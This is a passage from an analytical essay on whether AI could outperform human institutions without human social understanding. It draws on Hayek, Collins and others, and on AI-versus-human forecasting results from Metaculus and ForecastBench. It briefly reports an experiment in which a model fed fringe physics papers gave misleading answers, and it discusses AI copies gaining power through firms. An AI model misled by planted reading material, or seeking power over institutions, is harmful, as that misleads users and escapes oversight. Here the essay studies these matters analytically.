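A thousand copies of the AI could still help it prepare for the judge by reading every relevant ruling and drafting a thousand versions of the argument. If the case depended on a precedent that nobody else had found, that work might win it, even if the AI understood little about the judge. But if the case depended on whether a witness seemed sincere or a request seemed reasonable, the AI would need to understand the judge to choose the version most likely to convince her.

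A task in which successes add up may also depend on one person's decision. The charity's AI could keep finding 1,200 donors a day until an official at the charity regulator, tired of the complaints, ordered it to stop.

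## The view that institutions run on human social knowledge and trust

Some people think most institutional work depends on things a machine can get only from people. For example, a regulator can stop a fundraising AI with one order because other people recognise the regulator's authority. Some who hold this view are thinking of knowledge that people have and can't easily pass on. Others think that human ability belongs mostly to societies, so a machine has to rely on a society for it, or that any large undertaking needs authority and trust. Each of these arguments could be right or wrong independently of the others, because a machine could learn everything a judge knows and still lack a judge's authority.

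### Knowledge spread among many people

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central board could ever have enough information to direct a whole economy. He was answering colleagues who believed that a board with enough information could do so. A board can appoint scientific experts, but an economy also depends on "knowledge of people, of local conditions, and of special circumstances". A shipper makes a living by knowing which steamers will sail half empty, and an estate agent by knowing about opportunities that won't last. Statistics leave out this kind of knowledge because they count different things as the same. This knowledge also changes daily, so Hayek wanted to leave decisions to the "man on the spot".

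The obstacle Hayek describes is a lack of information rather than of intelligence. He grants that a single mind with all the information could conceivably find the solution that markets find. But a planner a thousand times cleverer than any economist still wouldn't know about the half-empty steamer unless somebody reported it. His argument therefore implies that an AI would need access to what people know, rather than any particular level of capability.

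Hayek's main example also gives some support to those who think AI could outperform institutions without understanding people as well as humans do. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and thousands of users economise without knowing what caused the shortage or who else needs the metal. The market coordinates strangers who understand almost nothing about one another, but only because a few people on the spot noticed the shortage and acted on it.

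### Moving local knowledge to the centre

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI could weaken Hayek's objection by making local knowledge transferable. Their model fits a café chain with a headquarters and two local managers. Each café needs equipment, such as ovens, which is worthless without knowledge of what the neighbourhood likes to eat. No contract can specify how hard a manager should work at learning local tastes, so the parties agree in advance who will own the equipment and later divide the proceeds according to what each contributes to the partnerships they could form.

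If the knowledge stays in the managers' heads, the chain does better when the managers own the ovens. A manager who owns her oven can run the café alone if talks with headquarters fail, so she has more reason to learn what her customers want. Headquarters has the same incentives either way. This result expresses Hayek's conclusion mathematically.

The result can reverse once AI turns the knowledge into data that headquarters can own. Central ownership is then certain to be better if:

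λ > 1 + 3α

Here λ is the factor by which central coordination multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort, and α is the share of the uncoordinated value she could obtain without headquarters. If she could obtain a fifth of that value alone, coordination would have to make her extra effort more than 1.6 times as valuable.

Headquarters must also be able to process what it receives. If there are N similar cafés and headquarters can handle only K of them, the condition becomes:

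λ > (N ÷ K) × (1 + α × (N + 1) ÷ (N − 1))

With 100 cafés and the same α of one fifth, λ has to exceed about 2.4 if headquarters can handle 50 cafés, but only about 1.2 if AI lets it handle all 100. On this account, institutions keep decisions local because knowledge is hard to move and process, and AI makes both easier.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig assume AI that can do all human cognitive work, presumably including understanding customers, but the companies in their historical examples centralized decisions with much simpler systems. In the 1980s, headquarters at Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, call in extra staff and hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores by satellite from 1987, and central managers came to decide what each store would stock. Neither system understood people, but sales records contained enough of what local managers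 knew about demand for headquarters to make these decisions.

Biscuit sales are an easy case because a till records every success. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that people often read faces and voices better than machines do, and that machines do badly in rare situations with little data, but they expect both human advantages to shrink. A housing officer who senses that a tenant is afraid of her partner is using knowledge that isn't recorded the way sales are.

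The economist Avi Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, doubts that AI would move knowledge only towards the centre. Much of a franchise's unwritten knowledge is at headquarters, in marketing and supply, while a manual already sets out many local decisions. AI could give a restaurant owner the forecasting skills of a large chain and make the chain unnecessary. He also questions whether a model of a firm can support conclusions about Hayek and whole economies. His objection matters a great deal for who will hold power, but less for whether machines can acquire local knowledge, since knowledge has to become transferable to move in either direction.

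People may also withhold what they know or give false information. Hayek noted that others can use what a person knows only if they leave the decision to that person or obtain "his active coöperation". An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, which studies free expression and technology, gives an example from Maoist China, where provincial statistics exaggerated the harvests, the central authorities took crops based on those figures, and over 30 million people starved. The essay predicts a similar problem if senior officials start to judge their juniors by AI-written reports, because the juniors can have staff write documents that make them look good. An AI could check some claims against satellite photographs or bank records, but to judge the rest it would need some understanding of people to work out who was lying.

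Local knowledge also needs constant renewal. In a theoretical paper summarised in MIT Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026), Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar argue that people add to society's general knowledge when they learn things for themselves. If AI agents reduce the reward for learning, that shared knowledge could gradually disappear. The café model contains a small version of this problem, since a manager who no longer owns anything has less reason to find out what her customers want. A machine could observe the customers itself, but it would need to be good at observing them.

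### Knowledge that comes from belonging to a group

Some knowledge is hard to pass on even when its holder is willing. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi used the term "tacit knowledge" for what people can do but can't fully explain, such as riding a bicycle. The sociologist Harry Collins, in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, later divided tacit knowledge into three kinds.

"Relational" tacit knowledge could be put into words, but people may keep it secret or not realise that anyone needs it. Collins found an example among scientists building an early type of laser. Some worked from circuit diagrams and naturally put a heavy component on the bench, which made the connecting wire too long for the laser to work. Others knew a successful group and copied its habit of mounting the component upside down just above the electrode, which kept the wire short. They didn't need to know why this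 helped, and the reason became widely known only later. An AI could obtain this kind of knowledge by asking enough questions or watching enough laboratories.

"Somatic" tacit knowledge is bodily skill, like balancing on a bicycle, and Collins thinks science can in principle explain it. He is much less hopeful about explaining "collective" tacit knowledge, which people acquire by living in a society. A machine can do much of a master baker's work, but the baker also judges how imperfect a loaf can be by the community's standards. Interpreting a greeting also takes collective knowledge, because it can seem warm, sarcastic or mad depending on the situation. Officials rely on this knowledge when they decide that a late form is excusable or that a joke at a hearing has gone too far.

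Collins leaves open the possibility that machines could have it. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, his reply to two reviewers of the book, he says that nobody can explain it "as far as we can foresee", but that some genius might do so tomorrow.

Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, apply the idea to AI through an earlier study of physicists who look for gravitational waves. Collins had sent the physicists a paper by a physics professor that rejected the standard design of their detectors. One of them called it professionally done, with clear figures and mostly well-explained equations, but they decided not to study it further. They had never heard of the author or the journal, the style seemed wrong, and they recognised a familiar kind of attack on relativity that physicists had long since left behind. Collins and Thorne argue that physicists learn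 to make such judgements mostly through talk within small groups of experts, and that language models don't have access to this talk.

The argument depends on what models can't access. Collins and Thorne did not test whether a model would have rejected that paper, and they admit that a model might arrive by chance at similar criteria from written sources alone. But they argue that physicists wouldn't trust a purely statistical test, because it would also reject every radical new idea, including those that turn out to be right. One of the physicists mentioned the risk of missing an unknown Einstein.

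*Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026) describes a related experiment in which researchers based a version of ChatGPT on ten papers from viXra, an online archive that hosts a good deal of fringe physics. When asked about gravitational waves, it gave fluent answers that agreed with the fringe papers, and the researchers who weren't physicists could not have spotted the problem without help from those who were. Ordinary ChatGPT agreed with the experts. The experiment shows that what people give a model to read can badly mislead it, which is a serious weakness in an institution full of interested parties. But it doesn't show that a model with ordinary training lacks the physicists' judgement, especially as the questions concerned well-established physics.

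Collins's own research is in some ways encouraging for AI. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (2024), he says that people who immerse themselves in a group's language can become indistinguishable from its members in conversation, even without doing the group's practical work. He and his colleagues tested this by having people from one group try to pass as members of another. Language models have an enormous amount of language, but Collins argues that they get it in the wrong order. Children first learn from a small, trusted family that things have stable names and that people should tell the truth, whereas a model reads everything on the internet at once. He suggests that even a conscious newborn who could read the whole internet, but had no other upbringing, would form no stable picture of the world.

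But he allows that models which understood speech and recognised objects well enough might acquire something equivalent to a childhood. Collins and Thorne can also imagine a model joining a community of physicists and learning from its conversations, as Collins did over 45 years, though it would also need a general training in physics. They worry most that nobody could control what the models learned. If they are right, a machine needs a suitable upbringing more than greater intelligence. Such an upbringing would be possible, though it could take years and depend on people letting the machine into their meetings.

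How much this matters depends on the work. Collins and Thorne think machines could do well in fields such as molecular biology, where researchers agree on methods and mostly need to solve many well-defined puzzles. They find it very hard to see how computers could contribute to the science of Covid lockdowns, which had to weigh schooling against health and allow for people's willingness to obey. Most ministries do both kinds of work.

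### Whether human ability lies in brains or in civilisation

If people learn so much from their communities, much of what looks like individual intelligence may belong to society. *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, a 2017 essay by the AI researcher François Chollet, argues that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in civilisation's tools, books and institutions. In his view, a clever human raised in the jungle would achieve little more than other apes. He concluded that an AI with a superhuman brain might achieve no more in the modern world than a clever person does, and that self-improvement would be gradual because civilisation as a whole has to do the improving.

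Yudkowsky replied soon afterwards, putting more weight on the brain. Chimpanzees have lived in human homes without learning algebra, so access to civilisation isn't enough. Both have a point. A chimpanzee lacks the brain to use a library, but libraries let people today do things that people with similar brains couldn't do ten thousand years ago. Chollet's comparison with the jungle fits current AI poorly, though, because language models start with a large part of civilisation's written record.

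A machine can also learn some skills without any help from culture. Collins notes that a machine can learn to beat anyone at chess in a day or two by playing millions of games against itself. This works because the rules of chess are completely defined. Courts have written rules too, but much of their work is deciding what those rules mean in cases nobody expected.

By Chollet's argument, an AI would have to compete with civilisation as a whole to race ahead of everyone, but replacing a single institution would require much less. A tax office also relies on schools, laws and accounting textbooks that it didn't create, and an AI can use the same ones.

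Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about today's systems in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*. They compare large models with writing, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use what other people know, and think it is a mistake to see the models as intelligent agents. A market price condenses a lot of detail about production into one number. A language model condenses a huge body of human writing, with some loss, into a system that can answer questions. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application draws on the writing of thousands of earlier applicants, and on the judgments of the many people whom AI companies pay to rate answers.

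If this view is right, an AI that writes a tactful letter relies on the social understanding of the people who wrote its training data. Cortés similarly relied on Malintzin's knowledge of languages he couldn't speak. But an AI can use other people's understanding without having much of its own, and after training it can keep doing so without asking them. Whether the understanding is the AI's own may not matter to a tenant who receives the letter, or to a housing association that no longer employs anyone to write it.

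However, Farrell and colleagues point out that large models tend to be most accurate in common situations and least accurate in rare or entirely new ones. This is a weakness of borrowed understanding because institutions spend much of their time on rare situations. People can often settle the ordinary ones themselves, so a family court, for example, sees the divorces that couples couldn't agree on.

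Farrell and colleagues do not think machines must always depend on people in this way. They see no reason in principle why an artificial system could not learn about the world for itself and set new goals, as brains do, but in early 2025 they judged that all such systems were far from human ability. They also argued that making large models bigger would not turn them into agents. Even if that is correct, it doesn't show that large models can't outperform institutions. Markets are social technologies too, and Hayek argued that they outperform planning boards.

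The Knight essay, which builds on this work, gives a more direct reason to doubt that AI could replace a bureaucracy. Officials constantly have to choose between goals that have no common measure, so no calculation can settle the trade-off. In the 1930s, for example, the Work Projects Administration, an American agency that created public jobs, had to weigh stimulating the economy against giving the unemployed immediate help. Officials reach workable compromises by adjusting to one another, often without orders from above. According to the essay, there is no sign that AI systems will soon do this more reliably.

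This seems true, but officials have no objective formula either. When two goals can't be measured on the same scale, a machine's compromise may be as reasonable as a committee's. It is harder to say why the unemployed should accept the machine's compromise. They may accept the committee's decision because an elected government appointed the committee, and a machine doesn't gain that kind of acceptance by reasoning well.

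### Authority and trust

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, argues in *the mistake of conflating intelligence and power* that real-life power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work with you. He thinks games such as Go and Diplomacy encourage people to see power as a reward for clever strategy. Donald Trump, he argues, is powerful because he heads a government that hundreds of millions of people consider legitimate, and his brain alone would not get him far. Patel also thinks that training AI to be good at tasks such as coding does little to give it this kind of power.

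He adds that intelligence helps groups much more than it helps their members. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but Britain had many people like him and built an empire. The economist Garett Jones has similarly found that IQ predicts the success of nations much better than it predicts a person's income.

Patel expects AI to become powerful through automated firms that outcompete everyone else in normal capitalist ways. He thinks this is a better picture of the future than one AI outthinking the world. A reader replies, much as Karnofsky would, that thousands of copies with shared goals could also act as a group. The copies would still need people's permission for much of what they did.

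Competition can partly replace trust because a customer only has to accept one product at a time. Someone who buys cheap insurance doesn't need to regard the insurer as a legitimate authority or know whether a person set the price. Human owners could register the firm and sign its contracts, though that leaves open how far it could run without people. Competition mostly can't replace trust in public institutions. A defendant can't take his case to a cheaper court, and a ministry doesn't lose its powers when a rival writes better regulations. Private arbitration is an exception, because the parties to a contract can choose who settles their disputes.

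Standing is distinct from skill, so this argument implies nothing about how capable machines are. It also does not rule out machines having authority, because people can grant it to them, and researchers have begun to run experiments on when people will. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note that people may still want a human judge to pass sentence even if a machine would do it as well, and that laws may require one. These are choices that a legislature could change.

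The economist Glen Weyl of Microsoft Research has a different reason for thinking that AI needs people. In a talk reported in the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, he said, much like AI Impacts, that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years in corporations, democracies and religions. In his view, these institutions hold together through "common knowledge", which everyone has and knows that everyone else has. In the story of the emperor's new clothes, each person can see that the emperor is naked, but they can't act on it together until a child laughs in public. Weyl thinks that separating digital systems from people makes them less useful, and also dangerous because they lose the feedback that would keep them stable.

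According to the Columbia Data Science Institute, which hosted another of his lectures, Weyl illustrates this with the paid commenters who flood Chinese social media with distractions. People there may privately agree, but they can't coordinate if they never find out. A machine that replaced a democratic institution might make better decisions but still do similar damage if citizens no longer saw one another taking part.

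Weyl's own remedies show that quite simple software can help create common knowledge. He praises a Taiwanese platform that groups users by their opinions and highlights the posts that people in opposing groups agree with. Community Notes, a similar system, attaches a correction to a post only when people with different views rate it as helpful. Neither system needs information about why people hold their opinions. They do part of a mediator's work with very little social understanding, but they rely on thousands of people to supply the judgements.

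If a corporation is already superintelligent, in his sense of the word, then institutions are a demanding standard for AI to meet. But a system could still exceed them, and it wouldn't necessarily have to be made of people, just as cars improved on horse-drawn carriages without using horses.

### Whether machines could ever master social life

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith make a much stronger claim in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). They argue that no machine, however powerful, could master human language or social interaction, which makes theirs the only argument for this view that claims impossibility. They reason that a computer can only run mathematical models, and that nobody can write a model good enough to reproduce how brains and societies behave. In their view, these are complex systems that keep changing, so data about their past is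 never a fair sample of their future.

The premise about changing societies is largely true and matches what Farrell and colleagues say about new situations. The Knight essay gives a political example, in which authoritarian governments would like AI to predict unrest but suppress the open dissent that would supply the training data.

It is less clear that a machine needs a model good enough to reproduce a society. Weather is also a complex system that no one can predict in full, but tomorrow's forecast is still useful. People also run courts and hospitals without a complete model of one another. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that people escape the limits of mathematical models because they don't rely on them at all. But nobody yet knows enough about how people manage without them to say that a machine couldn't do the same.

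Their claim about language is also hard to reconcile with language models. These systems learned to converse before anyone had written down an adequate theory of conversation, and the model that Hackenburg and colleagues tested was more persuasive in text than expert humans. This doesn't refute the claims about social life, because a conversation on a screen is much easier than years of working with the same colleagues. But it makes arguing that machines can't do something because nobody can model it risky.

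Even if Landgrebe and Smith were right about mastery, an AI would only need to make fewer or less serious mistakes than an institution to outperform it. A ministry planning a new benefit also has to rely on past experience of a society that keeps changing, and it often guesses wrong about how people will respond.

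## The view that little room exists above the best human teams

Some people think social events are partly random, and that the best human teams already predict most of what anyone could predict. If so, even a vastly superhuman machine would do only slightly better than those teams. On this view, when a ministry guesses wrong about how people will respond to a new benefit, often nobody could have guessed right, so a machine could not have done better.

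### The prediction

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor turned this view into testable predictions. In a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay that treats AI as a "normal technology" like electricity, they predicted that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They expected this to hold particularly for humans working in teams, and especially for teams with simple automated tools. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interest.

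Narayanan and Kapoor accept that machines are far better than people at chess, where fast calculation matters a great deal, but they think speed is irrelevant in most areas of life. Where it does matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people build a narrow tool for the fast part and keep control of the rest. Narayanan and Kapoor expect many other tasks to have a high "irreducible error", which no forecaster can avoid because the events are partly random. They think human forecasters are already close to that limit.

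The word "meaningfully" is somewhat vague, and the two authors say it isn't clear how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as poor calibration. If a machine beat people only because its 80% forecasts came true 80% of the time and theirs came true 70% of the time, it would be hard to say whether the prediction had failed.

### Irreducible error

The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting accuracy, makes the argument more precise. For a yes-or-no event, it is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 60% scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't.

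If the event's true probability is p and the forecast is q, the score will on average be p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to:

expected score = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The term p(1 − p) is the irreducible error, which depends only on the event, and (q − p)² is the forecaster's own error. If p is 0.7, a forecaster who knows this scores 0.21 on average, one who says 0.6 scores 0.22, and one who knows nothing and says 0.5 scores 0.25. So the forecaster who is off by ten percentage points still achieves three-quarters of the possible improvement over knowing nothing.

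The formula shows how people could be close to the limit, but it doesn't show that they are. Nobody can observe the true probability of a single election result. If a team averages 0.08 over many events, the irreducible part could be 0.07 or 0.03.

Even well-calibrated forecasters can have room to improve. Suppose a parliament is considering 100 bills, and 50 have a 90% chance of passing while the other 50 have a 10% chance. A forecaster who gives every bill a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated and has an expected Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. A forecaster who can tell the two groups apart and gives each bill its actual chance has an expected score of 0.09.

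A third forecaster who knew how each member intended to vote would do better still. An outcome that looks like chance to one observer may be predictable to another who knows more, like the half-empty steamer in Hayek's argument. The irreducible error therefore depends partly on what information a forecaster can get, and a machine that reads far more than a human team might lower it. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that some randomness will remain however much anyone reads. That is probably true, but we need evidence to estimate how much.

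Ordinary human forecasters have also proved to be far below the limit of what is possible. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, which found that "superforecasters", the best human forecasters, could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

### The argument from chaos

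Chaos theory gives a more general reason to expect a limit. In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially, so a forecast is useful only until the error becomes too large. That time is roughly:

T = (1 ÷ λ) × ln(Δ ÷ δ)

Here δ is the error in the first measurement, Δ is the largest error the forecaster can accept, and λ is the rate at which errors grow. Because of the logarithm, better measurements extend the forecast only a little. If errors double every day, instruments a thousand times more precise extend it by only about ten days.

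Weather is the standard example. More than about ten days ahead, detailed simulations of the atmosphere do worse than a guess based on past weather in the same place. Greater intelligence can't remove the problem entirely, because no instrument is perfectly precise and quantum physics sets a minimum uncertainty.

Some of this may apply to people. Single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, and if the brain amplifies tiny uncertainties, even a superintelligence could not predict some of what a person will do. That would also make people harder to manipulate. But neurons are not chaotic in other conditions, and nobody yet knows which behaviour dominates in the brain as a whole.

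Institutions often don't need to predict exactly what one person will do. A tax office can estimate how many people will file late without knowing which ones, much as a climate scientist can say that July will be warmer than January without forecasting any single day. This works only while the overall pattern is stable. In some chaotic systems, the pattern itself changes unpredictably, and Landgrebe and Smith say something similar about societies.

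Institutions can also manage what they can't predict. An expert pinball player can't calculate where the ball will be after a dozen bounces, but tries to keep it where the flippers can control it. A government that can't foresee the next recession can arrange for unemployment payments to rise when one begins. This kind of control requires frequent observation and correction. A machine that checked every benefit account hourly might do it better than a ministry, even if its long-range forecasts were no better.

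The argument from chaos shows that a superintelligence would not know everything, but not how close the best human teams are to the limit. A machine could be far better than them without being close to omniscient.

### Whether small advantages add up

Even if people are close to the limit and a machine can gain only a small advantage over them, that advantage might be worth a great deal if the machine could use it many times. For example, in 10,000 independent contests where the winner of each gains one unit from the loser, a machine with a 52% chance of winning each contest would on average win 5,200 and lose 4,800, for a net gain of 400 units. The standard deviation of the total is about 100 units, so the expected gain is four standard deviations above zero, and the machine has almost no chance of a net loss.

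With only 100 contests, the expected gain is 4 and the standard deviation is about 10, so the machine would finish behind about three times in ten.

A small difference in Brier score can also mean a large difference in profit. In the earlier example, forecasting 0.6 instead of 0.7 worsened the average score by only 0.01. But suppose a prediction market, where people trade contracts on future events, offers a contract for 60 cents that pays a dollar if the event happens. A trader who knows that the true probability is 0.7 makes an average of 10 cents per contract, a return of about 17%.

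The large gain depends on the contests being independent, and in institutional work they often aren't. A bank that makes 10,000 loans in one region may lose money on many of them when house prices fall. If each pair of the 10,000 contests has a correlation of just 0.01, the expected gain is still 400, but the standard deviation rises from about 100 to about 1,000. The machine then has roughly a one in three chance of finishing behind. Copies of one AI could easily create this problem, since if one copy misjudges something, the others probably will too.

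An advantage in a contest can also shrink as opponents learn. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* quotes a co-founder of the forecasting company Preseen, who expects AI systems to dominate popular prediction markets soon. If he is right, bots will mostly trade against other bots and earn little from being better than human traders.

Reported profits don't yet show how large the machines' advantage is. According to the Hindustan Times, one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, the sixth-best return in the market's history. Someone making only fair bets would have at most about a 1 in 55,000 chance of doing this, but if a million people tried, as many as 18 might succeed by luck. FutureSearch, another forecasting company, reported a respectable but much smaller gain of 6% on $100,000 over about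 three months.

Whether a small gain in accuracy is meaningful depends on how many separate decisions the institution makes with it. An insurer that prices 10,000 policies can rely on a 2% advantage, but a cabinet decides only once or twice whether to close schools in a pandemic.

### Professionals against bots

The most direct tests of the prediction come from the forecasting platform Metaculus, which compares AI programs, or "bots", with elite human forecasters it calls Pros. In early 2026, 173 bots forecast 297 questions on subjects ranging from elections to Tesla's car deliveries. Ten Pros forecast 99 of the same questions, and the bots could not see the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus combined the ten Pros' forecasts into one and did the same for ten of the best bots, usually by taking the median.

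The bots scored an average of 1.25 points per question below the Pros, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.87 points below to 2.37 above. In mid-2025, on 93 questions, they had been about 20 points behind. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores for every season, including a later one in which the bots were closer still.

| Season | Bots' average score against Pros | Statistically clear win for Pros |
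|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The 2026 results don't prove that the Pros and the bots are equally good, because small differences are hard to detect. If the true gap were 1.25 points and scores varied as much as they did in spring, Metaculus would need more than 800 questions for the gap to reach twice its standard error. The Pros did better on 64% of the spring questions, but many of the bots' wins were larger.

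Combining the bots' forecasts also helped, but adding more bots improved the result only while those bots were good. A combination of all 274 summer bots scored 12.08 points below the Pros. In spring, the best single bot scored 4.51 points below the Pros' combined forecast, and nine of the ten Pros individually beat every bot, but only four did in summer.

So far, these results are consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. If people are near the limit, bots should improve quickly, catch up and then stop improving. But bots would also catch up first if they were about to overtake people, and two close seasons can't show which is happening. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI could pass its Pros by mid-2027. A clear lead for the bots over several seasons would be strong evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, especially if the bots still led when only geopolitical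 questions were counted.

### ForecastBench and the Metaculus Cup

Results from ForecastBench, a continuously updated test of AI forecasting, have led to stronger claims. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system came from the company Cassi AI. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap as large as the one between them would arise by chance about 41% of the time.

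According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, the gap had been clearer in October 2025, when superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 on ForecastBench and the language model GPT-4.5 had a score of 0.101. If the superforecasters had known the true probabilities, that difference would mean GPT-4.5's forecasts were typically off by about 14 percentage points.

ForecastBench uses "dataset" questions, which are generated automatically from sources such as economic statistics and share prices, and "market" questions, which come from forecasting platforms. By July, 17 systems ranked above superforecasters on a preliminary table that includes a system once at least 225 of its dataset questions have answers. Dataset questions suit machines because answering them well depends on looking up a lot of data. Cassi AI's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions, which more often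 concern unusual events.

The Forecasting Research Institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to estimate statistically how they would compare with newer systems. It cautions that this estimate becomes less reliable with time, and that the results are more consistent with parity than with a win for AI.

Systems may also get much of their accuracy on market questions from other forecasters, because ForecastBench gives them the current market price, which combines many people's judgements. *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis (Dominus, 2026), compared every entrant that had enough results with the price it had received. As of 11 August, 442 had done worse than the price, and none had beaten it after allowing for the number of tests. Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters came closest. The market price may be near the limit of accuracy for everybody,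 as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. Most systems may also stay close to the price and add little of their own.

The result that attracted the most attention came on 5 September 2026, when an AI won the Metaculus Cup, an open contest with hundreds of entrants, for the first time. The Hindustan Times reported that other AIs came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. The winning bot's developer, Jeffrey Liang, had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. In the summer 2025 Cup, a bot built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had finished 37th of 551.

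The Cup compares individual entrants, and the people who enter aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), an essay from the newsletter Telling the Future, says recent tournament successes are more like exhibition results than results from strict head-to-head contests. Its caution is more persuasive because its author works with Preseen and so has some reason to want AI forecasters to look good.

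### Combined forecasts and real teams

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that ForecastBench never tested a team. The company says the 2024 human benchmark came from individuals who worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. Superforecasters normally discuss questions and revise their forecasts as news arrives. The company also cites randomised trials in which teams consistently did better than individuals.

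A reader of an earlier ForecastBench announcement, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*, complained of the opposite bias. The reader thought it unfair to AI to compare one model with the median forecast of a crowd of superforecasters, because a crowd's median is usually more accurate than any one member's forecast.

Both objections are reasonable, because combining forecasts gives people only some of the benefits of a team. Taking the median cancels many individual errors, but a forecaster who missed a court ruling still doesn't learn of it from another who read it. Shaw's groups in 1932 did better partly because members noticed each other's mistakes. The Metaculus comparisons also combined forecasts after people had made them, so they don't test what discussion adds. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction singled out teams, and its hardest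 test, a comparison between AI and teams that discuss their forecasts, has not yet been done.

Good Judgment also doubts that the questions resemble those decision-makers ask. One "market" question was whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, which anyone can check in a sports database. This objection is stronger than the company's citation of Metaculus's report that Pros led "by a large margin", since that margin largely disappeared in the 2026 seasons.

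Good Judgment's evidence that superforecasters are still better is fairly weak. It says that in September 2025 superforecasters were 100% certain the US Federal Reserve would cut interest rates, while market prices implied a chance in the low 90s and an AI system's forecast dipped below 90% for a time. The Fed did cut rates. But moving from 90% to 100% improves the Brier score by only 0.01 when the event happens, and one meeting can't show whether certainty was justified. A long record of such forecasts compared with the market's would be better evidence, and Good Judgment says that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions.

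A fair test would put AI systems against teams that talk, update their forecasts and use their normal tools. But it would be hard to separate the human side from the AI side, because many top forecasters already use AI for research. One who works at the start-up Mantic treats his company's system like another professional forecaster. Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison allows people only "simple automated tools", so a win for a team that relied on a frontier AI system would do little to support their view.

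### Forecasting people without much judgement

The bots' progress matters for the wider question because many of the events they forecast are things people do together, such as voting or passing laws, and a bot can predict these without knowing the people involved. Telling the Future gives judgement less weight than its author once did. He used to think language models would struggle because they haven't lived and so lack people's tacit knowledge of how things tend to go. He now thinks people often rely on judgement because a full analysis would take too long, whereas a bot can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. Preseen's system, for example, read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer one Cup question.

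The bots replace a feel for politics with records of how often similar things have happened, which is the kind of bypass one would expect from Karnofsky's argument about numbers and speed. They still make mistakes, such as being overconfident and missing connections that other forecasters would notice, but people make those mistakes too.

But institutions also need to predict the effects of their choices. A ministry may want to know what will happen if it raises a benefit and what will happen if it doesn't. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a November 2026 blog post, says AI now equals or beats top human performance on ordinary questions, but treats AI's ability to make these "conditional" forecasts as unsettled. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts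 who spoke to the blog's author still thought AI was worse at conditional forecasts than top superforecasters.

An accurate conditional forecast may still not tell an institution what to do. Towns that hire more police may later have more crime because they hire when crime is already rising. A forecaster could predict this correctly, but a mayor who took the forecast as advice would cut the police for no good reason. To give useful advice, a system has to work out how the hiring itself would affect crime.

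Forecasts also have to cover a long enough period. The Metaculus Cup covers about four months, but the managers of a pension system have to plan for decades. The forecaster at Mantic thinks people still have an advantage when forecasting years ahead, but competent AI forecasters haven't existed long enough to test this rigorously.

Most institutions don't have a team of superforecasters to answer the shorter questions. The Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from such a team can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. A council that wants to know which of its forty schools will need new classrooms would rarely pay $400,000 for forecasts, but it could afford forty from an AI. Even if the AI were only as good as the best human teams, it could still be much better than the council's usual method, which might be one official's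 estimate from a spreadsheet.

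## Whether acting well among people requires a model of them

A council that has forecast how many school places it will need still has to build the classrooms, which means dealing with builders, parents and teachers, who all respond to what the council does. AI can bypass social understanding only if it can act well in such situations with little or no model of the people involved. Two mathematical theorems seem to rule this out, and researchers have also tested the idea by having machines play games with people.

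### The good regulator theorem

The title of Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's 1970 paper states that "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator is anything that keeps a system in a desired condition, as a thermostat does with a room. If the title were true of institutions, a good housing office would have to contain a model of its tenants.

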